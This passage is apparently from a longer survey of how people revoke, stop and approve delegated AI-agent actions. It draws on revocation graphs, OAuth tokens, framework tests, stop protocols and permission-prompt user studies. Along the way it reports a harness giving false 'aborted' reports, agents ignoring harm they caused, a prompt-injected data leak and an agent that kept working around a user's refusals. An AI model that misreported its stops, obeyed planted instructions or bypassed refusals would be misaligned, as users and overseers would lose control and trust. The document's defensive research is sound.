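*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies these ideas to agents shared by several people or organisations. It treats delegations as a graph, with an arrow, or edge, from each delegator to each of its recipients. The roots are parties that everyone trusts from the start. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root.

Let reach(G) be the set of agents that some path in the graph G reaches from a root. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that lose authority are

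lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where \ means "leaving out the members of". Every path to these agents went through e.

Suppose Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant both delegate to the flight agent, which delegates to a seat-selection agent. If Ana's assistant withdraws its delegation, lost(e) is empty, because both agents are still reachable through Ben's assistant. A system that treats the graph as a tree would cut off the flight agent and everything below it, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, can occur when a chain crosses company boundaries. If Ana's employer searches only its own records, it may disable the flight agent but miss a seat-selection agent that runs at another company and has no other source of authority.

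If Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant withdraw at the same time, the flight agent should lose its authority. But a program that calculates each withdrawal separately on the original graph will find no loss either time, because the other path is still there. The program has to remove both edges before it calculates the result, or update the graph after the first withdrawal. In about 21% of 39,991 sets of withdrawals tested on random graphs, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

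The main experiment used LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 runs and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents. They then tested five ways of revoking on 1,960 single withdrawals:

| Method | Exactly right | Shared agents with another parent that kept access |
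|---|---|---|
| VERA's edge rule | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Rechecking every agent against the complete graph | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Removing all of the recipient's authority | not reported | 0 of 320 |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | not reported |

Rechecking the complete graph was as accurate as VERA's rule, but it requires the service to hold the whole graph. Cascading revocation within only one organisation left agents with authority they should have lost in all 880 cases where revocation needed to cross an organisational boundary.

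VERA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment used the edge rule to define the right answer. The 320 cases are also 20 repetitions of the same workflows, so probably only 16 were distinct. The other methods' failure rate when agents share sub-agents is more useful, but the researchers designed these workflows themselves.

Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, which gives a better indication of how common such sharing is. In 31 of the graphs, an agent or step had several parents. They could test revocation on only the 18 graphs without loops, where a tree cascade gave the wrong result for 54.9% of edges. However, these graphs show how control moves through a program, and handing over control doesn't always involve granting authority.

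VERA also lets a service check a revocation without contacting a central authority. The delegator's organisation signs each delegation, and the recipient's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. This second signature stops a dishonest issuer from leaving out Ben's delegation to make the flight agent appear to have lost its authority. In the LangGraph tests, the verifier accepted all 500 valid proofs and rejected all 500 revocations by unauthorised signers and all 260 proofs with a missing delegation. For a graph of 2,000 agents, checking a proof took just under half a second. A service checks a proof once for each revocation, so this would not slow down every tool call.

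The edge rule doesn't fit every policy. If the travel folder required approval from both Ana and her manager, the flight agent should lose access as soon as either withdrew approval, even if a path from the other remained.

The rule also ignores the order in which people made their grants. In the example with Ana's manager, a path still runs from the manager through the assistant to the flight agent at time 40, so VERA would let the flight agent keep the right that System R would remove. VERA's rule causes fewer interruptions, and the assistant could immediately renew the flight agent's access on the manager's authority anyway. But under VERA's rule, the manager's grant now supports an agent she may never have heard of.

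Even when a shared agent rightly keeps its access after a revocation, it may need to stop a particular job. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that the agent could continue the first user's work under the second user's authority. If Ana revokes her delegation, the flight agent can keep booking for Ben, but it should not finish Ana's booking just because Ben's delegation keeps it active. Zhu and Wang would let a job continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another grant that is sufficient by itself. The system therefore needs a record of which grant each job relies on, in addition to the graph of agents. Zhu and Wang also address messages and reservations already under way when a grant is revoked, which removing an edge from the graph does not stop.

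### How a revocation reaches the services

VERA determines who should lose access, but it leaves the delivery of this information to other systems. A service that has not received Ana's revocation will continue to accept the assistant's requests. Sandhu and Winsborough consider some delay of this kind inevitable in distributed systems, because the information about rights is in one place and the check takes place in another. The main technical methods differ in how long the delay lasts and what happens when something breaks:

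| Method | When a revocation takes effect | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder that the owner can switch off | at the next use | an extra step for every use | nobody can get in if the forwarder fails |
| Deny list | when each service gets the new list | distributing and checking the list | a service may use an old copy |
| OAuth revocation request | immediately at the authorization server, perhaps later elsewhere | one request | some access tokens may work until they expire |
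| Introspection | at the next use | a query to the authorization server for every use | services depend on that server |
| New signing key | when each service stops accepting the old key | new tokens for everyone | other users' tokens stop working too |

If Ana has given the assistant a capability for the folder, she can't restrict its access by giving it a weaker one later, because it still has the first and may have copied it. In 1974, David Redell worked out a way for her to keep control. Ana creates an object called a forwarder, puts her own capability inside and gives the assistant a capability for the forwarder instead. The assistant can use the folder through the forwarder but can't take out the capability inside it. If Ana empties the forwarder, every copy of the assistant's capability stops working at once. She can also replace the capability inside with a weaker one, for example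 to let the assistant read files but no longer change them.

The assistant can put its own forwarder in front of Ana's and give that to the flight agent. The assistant can then cut off the flight agent, and Ana can cut off both. Forwarders also make it clear whose authority a shared agent is using. If the flight agent receives one from Ana's assistant and another from Ben's, each request has to go through one of the two. The owner has to set up the forwarder before sharing anything, because a forwarder can't recall a direct capability that someone has already handed out.

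How hard it is to revoke an OAuth token depends on what the token contains. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two types. The first is only a reference to a record at the authorization server, so the mail service has to query that server to find out what the token allows, a step called introspection. If Ana has revoked the grant, the server can reply that the token is no longer valid.

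The other type of token is self-contained. It carries its own scope, expiry date and signature, so the mail service can check it without contacting anyone. The check is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but the token is hard to revoke. If Ana changes her mind, the token still passes the check because its text and signature haven't changed. To stop it early, the authorization server has to notify every service that might accept it, and Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that no standard existed for this in 2013. The usual alternative is to issue tokens that expire quickly. Tokens that holders can narrow offline make revocation harder, because the issuer may not know that the flight agent's version exists.

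The revocation standard describes only how an application can revoke its own tokens, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls it. The server checks that the token belongs to the application that sent the request, so Ana can't use this method to stop an assistant that refuses to cooperate. She has to withdraw the grant through her mail provider, which the standard allows but doesn't describe.

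The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server can revoke both, it should cancel all access tokens from the same grant when it revokes the refresh token. If it can revoke only refresh tokens, the assistant can no longer renew its access but can keep using its current access token until that token expires. A token that the flight agent obtained through token exchange may also keep working. Ana would benefit from knowing which of these tokens a "disconnect" button cancels before she relies on it.

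A service can save time by caching the result of an introspection query for a few minutes, but it won't detect a revocation until the cached result expires. Similarly, System R checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction, so a revocation had no effect until the transaction ended. That delay matters little if a transaction takes a second, but an agent's session can last for days. If the authorization server doesn't respond, a service faces the same choice as when a lease runs out during an outage.

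A deny list lets a service check a token without querying the issuer at each use. The issuer publishes a list of tokens it has cancelled, and each service checks incoming tokens against its own copy. Ardur, for example, requires services to check a status list before they accept an agent's authorization. The issuer can remove an entry once the token would have expired anyway, so short-lived tokens keep the list short. If a service's copy is missing an entry, the service will treat the cancelled token as valid. *Revocation Statement* (2026), an Internet-Draft for signed notices of revocation, helps only partly. A signed notice proves that a particular revocation is genuine, but a service can't tell from it whether other notices failed to arrive. Each list therefore needs a date, and services should stop relying on one that is too old.

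Replacing the issuer's signing key is the least selective method. Once services reject the old key, every token signed with it fails, including copies and narrower versions that nobody recorded. This is useful when the key itself has been stolen, but Ana's mail provider could not reasonably disconnect millions of customers to revoke one grant after her travel plans changed. Revocation can be much more precise if the issuer uses separate keys. If the card service used a separate secret key for Ana's macaroon, it could delete that key to cancel the assistant's macaroon and every version derived from it.

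Ana may also need to tell the people her assistant has dealt with. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, generally protects a third party who reasonably believes that a representative still has authority. If Ana dismissed a human travel assistant on Monday, a hotel that had dealt with him for weeks and didn't know about the dismissal could often hold her to a booking he made on Tuesday. The details differ between countries, and it is less certain how courts would apply the rule to software. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that users should be able to end an automated agent's access to their accounts, but ending that access doesn't notify a hotel that has been exchanging emails with the agent. To be safe, Ana could write to the hotel herself, or the assistant's provider could send such notices automatically when she revokes a grant.

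## Stopping work that is already under way

Suppose Ana falls ill in the fifth week and cancels her trip. At 9:00 the hotel agent sent a booking request, and the hotel's server checked the agent's token and queued the request. At 9:05 Ana presses "stop". Her provider revokes the tokens, and the assistant and its two agents shut down. At 9:20 a program at the hotel takes the request from the queue and books the room. It doesn't check the token again, because the server already checked it at 9:00.

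The commit point is the moment after which a program can no longer take an effect back. For the hotel agent, this was 9:00, because it had no way to remove a request from the hotel's queue, even though the hotel booked nothing until 9:20. If the hotel had used a fence, which is a check that blocks any effect whose grant has been withdrawn, the commit point would have been 9:20 and Ana's stop would have worked.

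Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority in this way. Ana's project could have many:

| Carrier | Example | Why it outlasts the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Queue entry | a booking request waiting at the hotel | the hotel has already accepted it |
| Timer | a job that buys a flight at midnight | a scheduler starts it in a new process |
| Reservation | a room on hold that becomes a booking at 18:00 | the hotel completes it |
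| Retry record | a failed payment due for another attempt in an hour | the payment service makes the attempt |
| Webhook | a web address that the airline calls when a fare drops | the call can start an agent again |
| Sub-agent | a seat-selection agent at another company | it runs on that company's machines |

The hotel can still book the room even if Ana's screen correctly shows that the task is cancelled, the token revoked and the program closed. "Cancelled" means only that some system accepted or attempted the cancellation, "revoked" that the issuer no longer accepts one token, and "closed" that one process has ended.

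### What A2A and MCP promise

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company. MCP has a similar feature, Tasks, for long-running tool calls. According to Zhu and Wang, an agent that receives an A2A cancellation must try to cancel the task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. In MCP, a cancellation changes the task's recorded state, but the work itself may continue for a while.

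They consider such weak promises unavoidable, because some of the work may already be impossible to undo. The effect of a cancellation also depends on when it arrives. A system can usually discard a task that is only a proposal. Once the system has accepted the task, it may also have to remove an entry from a queue, and once the task is running, it may already have given credentials to other agents. Near the end, the final booking may go through before the cancellation takes effect.

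Cancelling one task can also fail to stop agents that have already used its results. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a smart-home assistant that controlled a lamp using a faulty schedule from another agent. In the median run, 13 faulty lamp commands could still be prevented when an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Rejecting the schedule at that point prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented them all but also shut down the assistant's other work.

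Clearing the queues would not have been enough either. Across a set of workflow tests, only 1 of 76 preventable actions had been issued when the alert came. Agents would have created the rest later, from data they had already read. Zhan and colleagues' proposed system therefore records which agent has read what, and stops only the affected work. In the lamp test, it blocked all the faulty commands while an unrelated automation agent carried on normally. The designers ran these tests themselves. The same problem applies to Ana's trip. If the hotel agent reports the wrong dates and she cancels its task, the flight agent may still buy a ticket for those dates.

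### When "aborted" is not true

A stop can fail even when all the work is on one computer. The program that runs a language model's tools, stores the conversation and handles the stop button is called a harness. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out five rules for a stop:

1. No new tool starts, and the harness sends no new request to the model.
2. Open approval requests disappear.
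3. Helper agents stop and report who stopped them.
4. The model later receives a true account of what happened.
5. The program exits with the correct status code, after its closing routines.

Joshi tested these rules on Crewroom, a harness Joshi also built. The first three passed, but the last two failed when Crewroom ran a single task from the command line. In each of three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness then exited with the code for success. It also reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but that command ran to the end and kept the task open for 45 seconds.

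If the assistant reads a false report that a hotel payment was aborted, it may pay again. After a crash, the harness often cannot determine what happened, so Joshi recommends logging every action with side effects before it starts. If the log contains a start but no result, the harness should warn the model to check whether the action took effect before repeating it.

The rule about approval requests also matters because if a request stays on Ana's screen after she has stopped the assistant, a late click on "Allow" can still run the step. Joshi's results give other developers specific cases to test, but they don't show how common these faults are, because they come from one harness and a self-assessment by its builder.

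### Four promises in six frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the basic loop along with controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, published in July, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks against four promises:

1. Nothing subject to the approval happens while the agent waits for a decision.
2. A rejected action never happens.
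3. No action happens twice when the agent resumes.
4. Nothing takes effect after the user has been told that the agent has stopped or timed out.

Khan infers these promises from the names of the controls and their documentation, because the frameworks don't state them as formal guarantees. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution" rather than one branch of it. A failed test therefore shows that the software doesn't do what a user would reasonably expect, though the developers may have chosen that behaviour deliberately.

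The tests used small programs with ordinary functions and no language model, so a model's choices could not affect the results. Each action wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan compared the time of this line with the time of the pause or stop to determine whether the framework had behaved as promised.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice on resume | Action took effect after cancellation |
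|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, on a worker thread |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread |
| CrewAI | no approval before actions | not tested | yes, on a worker thread |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. In the other five frameworks, the pause stopped only the branch that asked for approval. Suppose the assistant asks Ana to approve a non-refundable room while a parallel branch pays the deposit. The payment goes out however quickly she answers, because the framework finishes the parallel action before it returns control to the program that could deliver her answer. Her "no" therefore can't stop the payment, which also breaks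 the second promise.

In a further test with 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in parallel with the approval, in the same step, ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. A developer who lays out the steps in advance can therefore prevent the problem by putting the deposit after the approval. This is harder if the model decides what to run in parallel.

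LangGraph and its JavaScript version performed actions twice because both rerun an interrupted step from the beginning. If the step sends an email and then asks for approval, the email goes out again when the user approves. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Whether cancelling an agent also stopped its tool depended on how the tool was written, which users can't see. In the Python frameworks, a tool that blocks while it works usually runs on a separate worker thread, and cancelling the agent did not stop that thread. Khan also tested tools written to be interruptible in three of these frameworks, and they stopped cleanly. Time limits varied more. Some frameworks let an action take effect after reporting a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, and the OpenAI SDK did not allow its built-in time limit on a tool that it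 couldn't interrupt. That restriction is inconvenient for developers, but it avoids giving users a false assurance.

Switching to sturdier infrastructure solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records completed steps so that long-running programs can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action when a program resumed, but a parallel action still ran while the program waited for approval. A cancelled action also took effect unless it regularly checked in with the engine. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

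### How often models trigger the gap

To find out whether real models cause such leaks, Khan gave four models three tasks chosen because they tended to produce parallel actions. Each model attempted each task 100 times in LangGraph:

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 |

In total, 215 of the 1,200 runs leaked. A leak occurred every time a model requested the sensitive action together with a harmless lookup. This was to be expected, because the test workflow always put the sensitive action on a branch beside the approval pause, and earlier tests had already shown how LangGraph handles this case. The new finding is how often the models made such combined requests, which varied greatly between models and tasks.

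The models behaved differently on ordinary work: on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 sets of tool calls that included a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did. The frameworks still had the gap, but the way the models grouped their calls mostly kept it from causing trouble.

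Those habits may not hold for every task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each required two independent changes, such as publishing software and notifying a team, the model requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Booking a hotel and telling the conference organisers is a similar task. Tasks that need at least two changes are common in at least one benchmark, τ-bench, whose reference solutions include them in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

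There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' bug trackers. Some users had seen a cancelled program run to the end or a resumed one start again. None reported that a parallel action had gone ahead while they were deciding, though a user might never notice this. The bug reports and the benchmark don't show how often it happens to people like Ana.

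### A gate outside the framework

Since the frameworks' own scheduling causes these failures, Khan proposes a separate program, SoundGate, that decides whether each action may go ahead. Before a tool pays or sends anything, it submits the action to the gate with an identifier for the agent's current run and a key for the action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the user has cancelled the run, refuse.
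2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action, so Ana's deposit would wait for her answer even if the framework had already started the payment tool. The rest of the agent can keep working because the gate holds only the submitted action.

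The key has to stay the same when the framework repeats an action and differ between separate actions. A key such as "deposit for hotel booking 17" would work. If the tool generated a new key for every attempt, the gate couldn't detect a repeated payment. If two bookings shared a key, the gate would block the second, which is inconvenient but easier to notice.

All of this works only if every action passes through the gate, a requirement called complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one payment tool to the gate, that tool can still pay after Ana says no, and nothing will reveal the mistake. To prevent this, Khan also shows how to configure Linux so that tools can open network connections only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error message. Writing to shared files and communicating with other programs on the same machine need additional restrictions.

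The gate can also fail. The safe default is then to stop, as with a lease that expires during an outage, so tools must not act while they can't reach the gate.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In 20 episodes from τ-bench, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median delay of about a thousandth of a second to each. These results suggest that the gate needn't interfere with ordinary work, as long as every tool uses it, though Khan designed both the gate and the tests, and 20 episodes is a small sample.

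Even with complete mediation, Ana could press "stop" just after the gate releases a payment and before the tool sends it, when the gate can no longer recall it. For the devices it controls, the runtime that Zhan and colleagues built checks each action again at the commit point while holding a lock that a stop command also needs. If the stop gets the lock first, the runtime blocks the action. If the action gets it first, the runtime records the action and lets it proceed, so Ana can see from the record that her stop came too late.

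A gate on Ana's side wouldn't have prevented the 9:20 booking either. It would have released the request at 9:00, five minutes before she cancelled, and it has no control over the hotel's queue.

### Root-scoped quiescence

The services that receive such requests have to help stop them. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a way to establish that one grant can no longer cause anything new, even if work under it has spread across several companies. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original source of authority, here Ana's grant to the assistant. Other people's work can continue.

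Suppose the hotel supports this protocol and the hotel agent has ordered a breakfast package as well as the room. The process would run as follows.

1. **Retire the root grant.** At 9:05 a central ledger marks the current version of Ana's grant as retired. From then on, nobody can delegate new authority under it. The ledger also fixes a list of the services involved and of the messages already sent under the grant. The hotel can still accept requests at this stage, because it hasn't yet installed a fence.
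2. **Install a fence at each resource.** At 9:06, before its fence is ready, the hotel confirms the breakfast package. At 9:07 it installs the fence, and at 9:20 the fence refuses the room booking. The hotel then has to provide a signed receipt for the breakfast package, which it accepted before the fence.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the ledger's list has a unique identifier. For each one, the receiving service has to report that it accepted the message, that its fence refused it, or that it expired.
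4. **Move shared work to another valid grant.** Suppose the assistant has also booked an airport taxi for Ana and her colleague Ben. The system can move this booking to Ben's grant, provided that his grant is still valid and sufficient by itself, and that the booking stays exactly the same.
5. **Give one of three answers.** "Yes" means that nothing new can happen under Ana's grant. "No" means that something is known to be still open. "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

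The second step avoids comparing clocks at different companies. Each service keeps its own ordered log, in which every action under the old grant comes either before or after the fence. If *k* is an accepted action and *b* is the fence at the same service, a "yes" requires that

*k* comes before *b* in that service's log

for every accepted action that relied on Ana's grant. Each action that was still unfinished when she cancelled, or that a service accepted between then and the fence, also needs a receipt.

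The third step is necessary because two services can both be idle while a message is travelling between them. The flight agent's server might report an empty outbox just after sending a request, and the airline might report an empty inbox just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but the request could still lead to a ticket. Let *T* be the ledger's list of messages, *S* the messages that the senders report, and *R* the messages whose outcome the receivers report. The system then requires

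*S* = *T* = *R*

It compares the individual identifiers. If it only counted messages, a lost request and a duplicate of another could cancel each other out.

Any known problem makes the answer "no", even if other evidence is missing. However long Ana waits, a service's silence never counts as a "yes". She may still owe money after a "yes", as she does here for the breakfast package, but the receipt lists the package, so she can ask the hotel to cancel it.

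### What the 17 tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Yes: nothing new can happen | 6 |
| No: something is still open | 3 |
| Cannot tell | 2 |
| Cancellation alone gave a false impression of a stop | 2 |
| Correct handling of a repeated or invalid request | 4 |

The most useful comparison tested the same kind of scheduled action under three conditions. With only a cancellation message, the action still took effect in both cases. It also took effect in the one case where the grant was retired without a fence. With the grant retired and a fence in place, the system refused the action in both cases. This supports the claim that the fence is what stops work already under way.

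All 17 results matched the expected outcomes, but Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and decided what to expect. A second program, which they also wrote, checked the records and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified versions. The actions were entries in a local file, and no real hotel, payment service or remote agent took part. The tests therefore show that the protocol can work as designed, but not that companies can or will implement it.

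Adoption is likely to be the main obstacle, because the hotel would have to identify which grant each request relies on, install a fence at the point where it confirms bookings, and issue receipts. An ordinary "cancelled" status from MCP or A2A doesn't contain this evidence. Zhu and Wang show that if a service offers neither a fence nor a complete list of pending work, "cannot tell" is the only sound answer. Ana would probably get that answer for most of her bookings today, but it would still be more useful than a false "stopped" because she would know to call the hotel.

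### Effects past the commit point

Stopping an agent cannot undo an effect that has passed its commit point. Once the airline has captured a payment or a mail server has delivered a message, Ana must take a new action, such as requesting a refund or sending a correction. The airline may refuse the refund or charge a fee, and the recipient may already have acted on the message.

The new action also needs authority. If Ana revokes everything at once, the assistant can't cancel the hotel room it booked that morning, and she has to do it herself while she is ill. A provider could offer her a short-lived cleanup grant that lets the assistant list and cancel this trip's bookings but not make new ones. It would have to be separate from the retired grant so that the fences didn't block it, and it should require her approval for any cancellation that costs money.

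Some actions have several commit points. A hotel may authorise a card payment, which puts the money on hold, and capture it later. Khan's gate can check each stage separately, but it can't combine them into a single action that happens completely or not at all. If Ana approves the authorisation and then rejects the capture, the hotel doesn't get the money, but the hold on her card remains until someone releases it or it expires.

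## What people understand when they are asked for permission

Many of the safeguards described so far ask Ana to decide. Progent needs her approval before a policy can expand, and Khan's gate holds a sensitive payment until she decides. Relying on such a permission prompt assumes that Ana will notice it, understand the action and its consequences, and refuse if the action is bad. Her refusal also has to take effect, which it did not always do in the frameworks Khan tested.

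Weaknesses at each step multiply. Let *n* be the share of bad requests that Ana notices, *c* the share of those that she understands, and *r* the share of those that she then refuses. The share of bad requests she stops is

*n* × *c* × *r*

If she manages 80% at every step, she stops only 51% of bad requests.

### Android's installation screen

Researchers studied permission prompts on phones long before agents used such prompts. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people noticed, understood and acted on this list. It reports a survey of 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and interviews with 25 others in the San Francisco Bay Area.

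In the interviews, participants installed a shopping-coupon app on their own phones and described what they were doing. The researchers did not mention permissions, and afterwards asked what had been on the previous page. Of the 24 people whose results counted, 4 (17%) had looked at the permissions. Another 10 had not looked but knew the permissions list existed, and the remaining 10 (42%) did not know about it. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. The interview sample was small, but the survey drew people from a different source and gave a similar result.

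The survey also asked three multiple-choice questions about what a permission would let an app do. Of the 302 people who completed all three, only 8 (3%) got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Some mistakes were still serious, though. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls. Even the researchers misjudged one permission at first. They later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer to their question about the camera.

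Still, a fifth of the interview participants could describe in detail a time when they cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this attentive minority could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants consulted. A reviewer can warn everyone about an app that demands their contacts, but reviews would help Ana less with her assistant, because its requests depend on her particular trip.

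### Requests that people did not expect

A person who reads an installation screen carefully still has to guess how the app will use its permissions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied what apps did after installation in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off.

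At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had requested access to something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. In total, they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and for 79 of those 149, they thought the app did not need the access to function. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

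Participants made these judgements in hindsight, after the researchers had pointed out each request, and none of them had to deal with an app that stopped working. Even so, people who had accepted a permission often objected to particular uses of it.

Asking every time would have been impractical, because requests that exposed sensitive data came to 5,111 per person per day, or one every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues also argue against asking only the first time, because the user may approve a request that makes sense at that moment and never learn of later ones in different circumstances. Ana could have the same problem. In the first week she lets the assistant read her mail to find the conference dates. In the fourth week it may search the same mailbox for her home address, because a hotel has asked for it, without prompting her again.

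### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

Coding agents often ask permission for actions that even experienced users find difficult to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered actual damage, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused known harm. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

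In one example, a user asked the agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The permission prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. The code would change "hello" to "replaced" in one file, but the user had to work this out by reading it. One of the available answers also let Codex use the editing command again without asking, and that command can change many other files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

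Ana's equivalent would be a prompt showing `confirm_booking(offer=7731)` instead of "Pay 420 euros now, with no refund". The agent might not be able to explain the effect correctly either. In 68% of the reports that described how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose that the file system, which carries out the changes, should list the affected files.

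The reports can't be used to measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely write a report when a prompt has worked. Better prompts would have prevented only some of the damage. The model's behaviour was a factor in 168 of the reports and harness failures were a factor in 218, and many reports belong to more than one group.

### Consequences that depend on earlier steps

A permission prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary,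 so the user would need to know how the agent made the file to recognise the problem.

The researchers tested four versions of a prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one version and answered 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
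| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A test of a permission prompt should count how often people approve harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A prompt that frightened people into refusing everything would stop every harmful request, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

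Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence, such as "this file contains your passport number" in Ana's case, may help further, but the experiment was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the consequence stated approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people who saw the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

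Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took about twice as long to answer it as the shortest one. The statements in the experiment were also correct, whereas in practice a program would have to work out the consequences. In a separate test, the program that Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 violations.

### How practitioners decide

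People who regularly answer permission prompts develop rules of thumb. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

The practitioners preferred access with a limited scope. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 81.3% were more willing to approve a request with clear boundaries. They also considered whether they could reverse an action. Requests to delete files made 69.2% less willing to approve, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The reputation of a tool's maker or experience with the tool made 57.0% more willing.

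These rules are sensible, but they can mislead. Read access is less safe than it looks if the agent can also send mail. Deleting a file looks more dangerous than sending a message, but Ana can restore the file from a backup, while she cannot recall the message. Trusting the assistant's maker also helps little when a stranger's email prompted the request. In the survey, 58.9% of respondents would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but Ana's assistant needs that access from the start. The respondents mainly had coding agents in mind, so they may have seen less reason to allow it.

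Tiredness and deadlines also affected how closely people read. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Ana's assistant learned from her approvals during a busy week, it could permanently allow actions she had approved only because she was in a hurry.

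A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the earlier refusals. If Ana refuses to let the assistant send her passport scan to a booking agency, she needs a way to say whether she objects only to sending the scan or to sharing any passport details.

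The study relies on volunteers' self-reports, and people may overestimate their vigilance. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with compromised agents. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% correctly identified it.

### Approval rates and consent fatigue

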